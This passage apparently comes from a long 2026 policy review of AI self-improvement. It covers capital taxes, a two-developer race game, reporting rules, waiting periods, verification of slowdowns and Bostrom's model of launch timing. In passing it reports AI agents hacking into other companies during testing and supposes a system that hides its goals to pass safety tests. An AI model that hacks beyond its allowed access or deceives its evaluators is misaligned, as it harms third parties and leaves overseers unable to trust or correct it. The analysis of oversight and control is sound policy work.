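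The possibility that people would resist is a serious objection, because societies rarely accept large losses quietly. Local campaigns have already stopped some American data centres. But Jedlička predicts conflict without predicting that the resisters would win, and the outcome depends heavily on whether people resist before or after AI has replaced them. A boom might delay resistance, because people whose living standards are rising have less reason to protest.

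Even if people did lose influence, some would think it fair in exchange for greater wealth. If the economy grew to a thousand times its current size, one percent of it would be ten times what the world now produces. Shared equally, that would make nearly everybody richer than they are today. It would be an enormous improvement for someone in poverty with no real vote. But people without influence would have no way to make the owners of the other 99% keep paying.

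### Handing over decisions voluntarily

People might choose to give AI control because it made better decisions. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less corruption and better public services. They imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and eventually what the existing law is.

Suppose a finance minister lets an AI draft the national budget. The first draft is better than the civil servants' version, and so is every draft after it. The ministry stops replacing the civil servants when they retire. Each step is sensible, but fifteen years later nobody in the ministry can find mistakes in the budget or write an alternative. The minister never agreed to this result and still has the legal right to reject the budget.

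A country has handed over authority to an AI system, and not just a task, if it can no longer overrule the system or if overruling it would cause so much damage that nobody would dare. Somebody who lets a navigation app choose the route has handed over only a task, because they can take it back at any time. People can lose the practical ability to overrule AI long before they lose the legal right, so governments that wanted to keep control would need to keep training people to do the work and sometimes have them do it. That would cost money and look more wasteful as AI improved.

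A handover of power is hard to call a loss if people understood it, chose it freely and would choose it again. But company boards and officials would make most of these choices, and everyone else would live with the results. Later generations couldn't consent at all. A majority that voted to hand over power permanently would also take away the next majority's right to change its mind.

### What the remedies would cost

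A tax on capital is the most obvious way to share the gains. Trammell and Patel consider a steeply progressive one essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They also acknowledge that a tax that discourages saving would slow growth, because growth depends on how much people save in an economy where machines build more machines.

Capital can also leave the country, and it would leave faster if returns were high. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it as the high-tax country after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this happens within a year. International agreement would help, but a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too powerful for anyone to punish.

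Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Taxing large inheritances should do less to discourage saving, because about half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to spend. Land and minerals can't move abroad, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them couldn't replace most people's wages.

Governments could tax the gains to guarantee everyone an income. Once an economy had grown 60-fold, a 10% tax shared equally would give each person six times today's average income. The early years would be much harder. Suppose output grows by half while the labour share falls from 60% to 20%. Total pay would halve, and replacing what workers had lost would take a fifth of output. The government would have to find this money just as its revenue from taxes on wages was falling.

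An income guarantee also makes people dependent on whoever pays it. Today, governments rely on their citizens for money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which distributed the wealth from AI would have economic power over its citizens instead, and could threaten to cut off their income.

Public ownership carries the same danger, because whoever controlled the government would control nearly everything. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. A government might run the machines competently, since AI managers could compete with one another even if the state owned all their companies. Giving people shares in the machines would spread power more widely, and Trammell and Patel suggest starting with a grant to every baby. But some people would soon sell or spend their shares, and without wages they could never earn them back. Preventing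 this would mean restricting what people could do with their property.

Another approach is to steer technology so that people remain useful. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to give ordinary people control over it. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would forgo a growing fraction of the output it could have produced. Societies could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even after machines can do everything.

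Trammell and Patel think trying to keep labour essential for ever is hopeless, because the more workers earn, the more profitable it becomes to replace them. They are probably right about the long run. But a ten-year delay could still be worth a lot if voters used it to secure a share of the capital.

### Countries with no AI industry to tax

Most people live in countries that couldn't pay for these remedies by taxing their own AI companies. Bangladesh, for example, can tax its clothing factories. If robots in Texas made the clothes more cheaply, Bangladesh would lose both the wages and the tax revenue, and the robots' American owners would owe it nothing.

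Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average over roughly the past 75 years. They had plenty of workers who could become much more productive with imported machines and know-how. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace workers, because a country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Some countries could sell energy or minerals to AI companies, and the Gulf states' oil already attracts data centres. But even if the poorest countries owned all of the world's natural resources, their share of global income would probably stay below 5% for a long time. In practice, poor countries don't own all the resources within their own borders. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

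People in these countries could still gain as consumers. A free AI doctor would be worth more in a village without a clinic than in Boston, and open models could provide one without a foreign company's permission. A poor country could also carry on as before, trading mostly with its neighbours, as in Restrepo's zone without AI. But it would lose many of its export markets and have to compete with much richer buyers for fuel and fertiliser at world prices.

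Helping people in poor countries would cost rich countries very little. If rich countries' output grew 60-fold and they gave away 1% of it, the gift would equal 60% of what they produce today. But people in poor countries can't vote in rich ones, and they could no longer offer cheap labour in return. They would therefore depend on the generosity of foreigners even if every democracy survived.

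## Could governments and companies respond in time?

Laws, inspections and new forms of ownership take years to set up, and an intelligence explosion might not leave that much time. AI companies could provide some of that time by slowing down. Several of their leaders say the danger is serious, but all the leading companies are still building stronger models.

### Why developers carry on

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for not pausing: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He also thinks a careful company does more good from the front of the race. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often makes those companies take more interest in the practice. He accepts that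 staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade-off, since a company that races to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

Many employees are uneasy too. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

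One resignation hardly slows a company with thousands of staff, and a company that dropped out would likewise do little to slow AI development. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, someone else would take the lead and little else would change.

### A game between two developers

Conitzer uses a simple game to work out when this pressure leads to a bad result. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to its rival. It also causes damage that falls equally on both, with an expected value of *d*. This is an average over all possible outcomes, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 7.5 counts as 0.75.

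Suppose the risks add up, so that if one project does expected damage d, two do 2d. If both developers start, each gets 1 − 2d. If only one starts, it gets 1 − d and its rival gets −d. If neither starts, both get 0.

| Expected damage | Result if both start | If it starts alone | If only its rival starts | If neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| d = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
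| d = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

Starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − d whatever its rival does, so a selfish developer starts if d is below 1. If d is also above 1/2, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each makes the choice that is best for itself and both end up worse off than if neither had started. At d = 3/4, for example, each loses 1/2 when both could have had 0. At d = 1/4 there is no dilemma, because both come out ahead when both start. At d = 3/2, even a developer with no rival would lose by starting.

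The risks might not add up, however. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project would then add no danger, and a developer would get 1 − d whether it started alone or with its rival. With d at 3/2, its results look like this:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It starts | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| It holds back | −3/2 | 0 |

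Each developer now does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to change course alone, whether both are holding back or both are pushing ahead. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well enjoy some too, because the house will burn down anyway if it is that flammable. The neighbours are unlikely to choose this deliberately, but they could drift into it if they had always burned tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only huge ones. AI companies may be drifting in the same way, after years in which pushing ahead was fairly safe.

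A developer that starts loses 1/2 whatever its rival does, while one that holds back loses 3/2 if the rival starts and nothing if it doesn't. Holding back is therefore better if the developer is more than two thirds sure that its rival will hold back too. In general, the required confidence is 1/d. If d were 10, any chance above one in ten would be enough, so rivals who are very frightened of the technology need less trust in each other to hold back.

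This assumes that both developers have the same estimate of d. If their estimates differ, a single optimist can set off a race that everyone else fears. A developer that thinks d is only 1/4 will start, and a rival that thinks d is 3/2 then loses less by joining in than by staying out.

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between risks that add up and risks that don't. The game also treats starting as pressing a button, whereas companies automate their research gradually. Governments could create a similarly clear starting point by defining a red line, which would at least make it obvious when somebody had crossed it.

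### What the game implies for treaties

If d is 3/4 and the risks add up, both developers would be willing to sign a treaty, but each would gain 1/4 by breaking it. The treaty would therefore need inspections that could catch cheating and penalties greater than 1/4. If d is 3/2 and the risks add up, the developers would not need a treaty. They would only have to learn how dangerous the technology was, so research into the danger would do more good than diplomacy.

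If the risks don't add together, a treaty is easier to keep, because nobody wants to cheat while they expect everyone else to comply. Inspections would mainly reassure governments that the others were complying. But the treaty would depend on that reassurance, so a rumour could make it collapse. If one government wrongly believed that another had a secret project, it would start its own, and the other would then have a reason to do the same.

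At d = 1/4 neither developer wants a treaty, though other people might. Someone who owns no part of either company would suffer the damage from both projects. If the benefits went only to the developers, that person would end up with −1/2 while each developer gained 1/2, so the companies could agree with each other and still leave most people worse off. If the gains spread, bystanders could benefit too. Otherwise, only governments could protect them, by imposing limits that no company had asked for.

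Nobody knows which of these games the companies are playing. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to say.

### What governments would need to see

A government can't respond to an intelligence explosion it doesn't know about, and AI could take over most of a company's research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues want frontier companies to report standard figures to governments and independent auditors, including how much AI contributes to their research and how fast algorithms are improving. Companies would also report how they decide to use AI systems more widely internally, how they supervise those systems, and what has gone wrong.

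Companies have been slow to report some incidents. In May, Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test of its abilities. Google disclosed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal inquiry, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

California and New York both passed disclosure laws for frontier developers in 2025, and the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify which figures to report. California's law asks large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company could comply without revealing how much of its research AI was doing.

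Companies can also easily tailor written reports to the reader. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one that it treats as its real framework. Chan and colleagues suggest placing outsiders inside the companies, as America's nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have taken useful steps but haven't fully kept the promise, partly to protect commercial secrets.

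### How to slow an explosion

Governments would also need ways to slow a company down. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, and letting companies continue only if they monitor their automated research properly. Authorities and data centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs without switching off the whole site.

Amodei proposes requiring a company that builds a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop future models. The company would continue its research with the model it already had, and people would have time to test the new one.

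Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time this would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models AI takeoff. These are the group's median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
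| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait achieves this only if it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar answer for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They calculate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because the older model continues the research and is only slightly worse than the new one. Their calculation isn't independent support for Lifland's, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's model.

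How much four months would help depends on what people would do with the time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, but that the United States can't take that long by itself because its lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

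Any rule of this kind needs somebody to decide when it applies. Anthropic says a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. These terms are much easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be ahead when the pause is triggered. Chan and colleagues also want governments to write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI, and to rehearse them in war games. In Britain, the Government Office for Science has begun similar work with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures for policymakers to plan around, though the document is explicitly not government policy.

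Governments and companies can prepare to slow down AI self-improvement without committing to do it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend steps that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be overblown. For example, good measurements of automated research would also be useful to optimists.

### Checking that others have slowed down

Rivals will slow down together only if each can check on the others. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says he doesn't think this is a genuine call to slow down. A working system of inspections would settle the matter by showing whether Anthropic slowed down when the others did.

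Building that system is hard. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and its chips and electricity have many innocent uses. Anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. Inspectors inside a data centre would also have to distinguish AI agents doing research from those serving customers. Anthropic points to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that countries can verify agreements about complex weapons, but those methods, and the trust behind them, took decades to develop.

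*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people such as whistleblowers, so that if one method failed, another might still detect a violation. Much of this equipment does not exist yet.

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is "Plan A", a scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, agree to inspect each other, and stop training new models for a while, though they can keep running existing ones. When training resumes, frontier companies must publish their algorithms so that no company or country can build a secret lead.

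Secret projects would become more dangerous the longer the slowdown lasted. Suppose somebody hid 1% of the world's AI chips. If their software's efficiency kept tripling every year, then after a little over four years those chips could do as much as all the world's chips could at the start. A project with so few chips would struggle to keep up that pace by itself, but published algorithms would help.

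Critics of Plan A mostly doubt that it is politically feasible. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about how companies train AI but objects that the plan contains no procedures for making decisions. Even if inspectors confirmed that both countries had obeyed the rules, the two governments could still disagree about whether it was safe to train the next model. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that an alarmed president in the scenario reorganises the industry and binds the country for a decade, even though private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money and courts protect property. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

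These are good reasons to doubt that Plan A will happen soon, but weaker reasons to think it never could, since governments have signed unlikely treaties after a serious scare. In September the White House already took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It would not restrict anyone, but it could stop a rumour from starting a race.

### What governments did in 2026

The American government showed in June that it could act within days. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many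 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

That system controls who can use finished models, so it does little about an intelligence explosion. If the government blocked a model, the company that made it could still use it internally to build the next one, unless the order also covered internal use.

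On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems.

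The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which is very quick for an agreement between a government and six competing companies. But Trump called it only "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or standard way of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

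On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. But countries would still have to turn any principles agreed in 2027 into rules, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should wait for the international agreement.

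### What companies did

Companies also slowed down at times. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, according to Kahn (2026). In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers were worried. OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and that this set it back against competitors.

Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym,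 2026). Yet Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it considers this estimate slightly too low.

Both could be right. Anthropic may lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks, but its other research continues in the meantime, so the whole field arrives on almost the same date. The estimate also measures only time. If the extra staff prevented a theft of the model's weights or found a serious flaw in its alignment, the delay would have been worth far more than three days.

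Anthropic is also trying out a self-imposed 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that this helps more than the training delay, provided the company keeps it up throughout takeoff. No pause so far guarantees that, because the company that started it can end it whenever a rival gets too close. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

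OpenAI said on 30 November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. This is the trust problem in Conitzer's game. OpenAI proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Amodei prefers a law that would let the government block both the release of a model and its training.

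Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could end up in court, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had effectively made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The suit may fail, but even a weak one gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking. A slowdown required by law would largely avoid this problem, since the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

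### Restraints in the wrong hands

A government that can stop dangerous AI can also decide who gets to build it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except a favourite. If the test for "unacceptable risk" were vague enough, officials could approve a friendly company's model in a week and keep asking its rival for more evidence, all without breaking any rule.

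Such abuse would be hard to detect because a political favour could look like a sound safety decision to outsiders. The export-control action that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June shows the difficulty. I know of no evidence that the government meant to help Anthropic's competitors. But *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in November, shows how little information outsiders have for judging such decisions.

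Companies can also use safety rules against one another. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that opponents have long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules that would suit itself. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Slow licensing would hurt small companies more than rich ones, which can afford to wait and to hire people who know the forms.

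The waiting period is less open to this objection than most rules. It holds back whoever has just built the strongest model and gives the others time to catch up, so a leading company would be unwise to ask for it as a way to protect its position. It also requires less judgement from officials, who would mostly have to check that enough time had passed, though they would still have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger the wait.

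A government might also slow private companies while letting its army or intelligence services continue. The public would see a cautious policy, but a few officials would end up with far better AI than anyone else. One reader of AI 2040 thought a frightened American government might take over the companies. In China, stronger state control of AI could give the ruling party even more power over its people. A badly designed slowdown could therefore increase the risk of power concentration while reducing the risk of an AI takeover.

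Amodei wants governments to follow a well-defined process when they block models, so that decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. Courts could at least require officials to give reasons, and legislators could make the powers expire unless they voted to renew them. Applying the same limits to the government's own AI projects would probably help most, but it is also the rule a government would be most tempted to break.

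### Would it be fast enough?

Events in 2026 give optimists some support. People knew about recursive self-improvement for decades and did very little, but a few months after AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers, there was an accord, a series of pauses, and a public argument among the heads of AI companies about how to slow down. A more serious scare might prompt stronger action. AI could also help governments keep up, for example by reading thousands of incident reports or drafting a regulation overnight. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing for this now, because officials would need to know beforehand which systems they could trust.

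Faster drafting doesn't make legislators agree any sooner. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The quick measures of 2026 were either promises that companies could drop or decisions that officials made with little public explanation. Binding rules that apply equally to everyone, with inspectors and a right of appeal, are the most likely to survive a real race, but they take the longest to make.

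Legislators could avoid part of this problem by passing emergency powers in advance that would take effect only if AI was doing, say, 90% of a company's research. They would have to start soon. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, which is 15 months away, and a law that took two years to pass would come nine months after that date.

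## Could the gamble still be worth taking for people alive today?

People would also die while the world waited for a safer superintelligence, and they would miss its benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might eventually prevent most of those deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that pessimists overlook this cost. Some of them compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might die during a bypass operation. Without the operation, the chance of dying on any particular day is small, but the days add up, and the patient probably has only months to live. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody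 builds it. (In that case people die one at a time while new generations take their place, and much of the dispute is about whether this difference matters.)

The paper takes a person-affecting view of ethics, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, human extinction would be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the loss of later generations would not make it worse.

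### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07% a year, people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

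Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises the average remaining lifespan if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 means 1 − x must exceed about 0.03, so x must be below 97%. A smaller medical gain lowers the limit a lot. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x would have to be below 33%.

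The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life eight centuries from now as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72%.

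Risk aversion lowers the limit again. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. With Bostrom's standard setting for risk aversion, a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much, and the limit drops from 72% to 61%. That setting comes from research on how people value ordinary lengths of life, and it may still understate their risk aversion. It implies that someone with 40 years left would accept the coin toss if heads gave them slightly more than 102 years, but most people would probably refuse.

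### Hurry, then pause

These limits compare launching now with never launching, but people could also launch later, after more safety work. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, while some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

s × x > d₀ × (1 − x) − d₁

Here s is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk, d₀ is today's death rate (1/40) and d₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The left side is the gain in safety. On the right, d₀ × (1 − x) is the loss from people dying before a launch that would have saved them. Subtracting d₁ accounts for the time that people live while they wait. The best moment to launch is therefore when x has fallen to (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + s).

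| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People gain little by waiting if safety work is slow, and they don't need to wait long if it is fast. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the formula implies that launching immediately is better unless safety work is cutting the risk by well over 10% a year.

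Discounting at 3% somewhat lengthens the wait before launch in the model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. Risk aversion also tends to lengthen the wait, while a better life after the launch shortens it.

In reality, the pace of safety work would vary. Bostrom expects it to jump once the system exists, because researchers could then study the system and use it in their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. A month's pause soon after the system exists would therefore achieve more than a month's pause today. He argues that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good,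 for example by moving the work into military projects.

The plan relies on people learning a lot during the pause. One version of the model includes safety tests, in which a system with a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 60% of the time. But a system that hid its goals, as in Yudkowsky's example, might pass every test and make researchers more confident without good reason. The danger may also begin before the launch. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and the "swift" part of the plan might itself be an intelligence explosion.

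The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the 62 million people who die each year are less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are young enough to be unlikely to die soon. With the true death rate, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch once the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. If the risk started at 20%, the wait would be around ten years rather than eight months.

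### The old, the sick and the poor

The best time to launch differs from person to person. Suppose again that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. By the same formula, somebody with a one-in-ten chance of dying within a year should want to launch once the risk has fallen to about 50%, while somebody with a one-in-a-hundred chance should want to wait until it has fallen to about 8%.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many people think policy should, therefore makes the best launch date even earlier. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

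He also rejects the idea that a life is complete at about 70. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

This is a good answer to a healthy, well-paid pessimist who asks for a 20-year delay, since the delay would mostly harm other people. But the argument holds for the poor only if they would get the treatment.

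### An average that most people might never get

At a 90% risk of universal death, launching raises the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 140, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 140. But by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies immediately and loses the 40 years they would otherwise have had.

The gamble trades years that people can reasonably count on for years in the distant future. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 95% chance of reaching 50. Launching superintelligence would lower that chance unless the risk of it killing them was below about 4%, no matter how many centuries they might live if it went well. Someone who mainly wants to see their children grow up therefore has good reason to refuse the gamble, even if it would greatly increase their life expectancy.

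One critic pointed out that deliberately killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would also raise the average to 42 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what happens to life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the 97% figure alone can't justify going ahead.

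The calculation also assumes that everyone who survives gets the treatment. Suppose only a tenth of people do, and the rest gain nothing. The average after a successful launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, so launching raises the average if the risk is below 1 − 40/176, or 77%.

| Risk of universal death | Average years for the treated tenth | Average years for everyone else | Overall average |
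|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 1,260 | 36 | 158 |
| 50% | 700 | 20 | 88 |
| 77% | 322 | 9 | 40 |

The other nine tenths lose at every level of risk. If a lottery decided who got the treatment, each person could still hope to win, but in practice most people could guess from their income and nationality which group they would be in. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more, but leaves this outside the paper's scope.

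Getting the treatment late would matter much less than never getting it. If the nine tenths got it 20 years after everyone else, they would still live about 865 years on average after a successful launch, even counting those who died waiting. Medicines often become cheaper, and superintelligence might make them very cheap. Access would then depend on whether the people in control let everyone have them.

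Bostrom's main models also allow only two outcomes, a quick death or a long and better life. Even 1,400 years at half today's quality, perhaps under a permanent dictatorship, would count as 700 years at today's quality, an enormous gain. Anyone who considers the permanent loss of all political influence a serious harm in itself has to add it separately.

### How soon could people live longer?

In the model, the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because many new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Superintelligence would face the same delays unless it could make trials shorter or unnecessary.

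Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how long drug testing can take. The company announced in September 2026 that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. A more capable AI might have found the drug sooner, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and see whether their lungs got worse.

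A treatment for ageing might be quicker to test if it worked extremely well. Suppose a trial enrolled 10,000 older people, of whom 3% would normally die each year. If half took a drug that halved their death rate, about 75 of them would die in the first year, compared with 150 in the other half. Doctors would notice the difference almost at once. But a one-year trial can't reveal a side effect that appears after 15 years, and regulators would have to decide how much of that risk to allow. AI might predict such effects by simulating the body, though this would require good evidence that the simulation was right.

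Slow trials hardly affect the average in Bostrom's calculation. If treatment came ten years after the launch, survivors would still average about 1,100 years, and the limit would fall only from 97% to 96%. But among the people with the most reason to hurry, those with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year, about two thirds would die before the treatment arrived.

Trials also weaken the argument against pausing, because they can continue during a pause. Rentosertib is already in its trial, and developing it did not take superintelligence. If existing AI can find more drugs like it, some of the medical benefits will arrive even if developers wait. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify more patience. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now.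 Waiting that long might then make sense, since most people alive today could expect to survive it.

### Children and future generations

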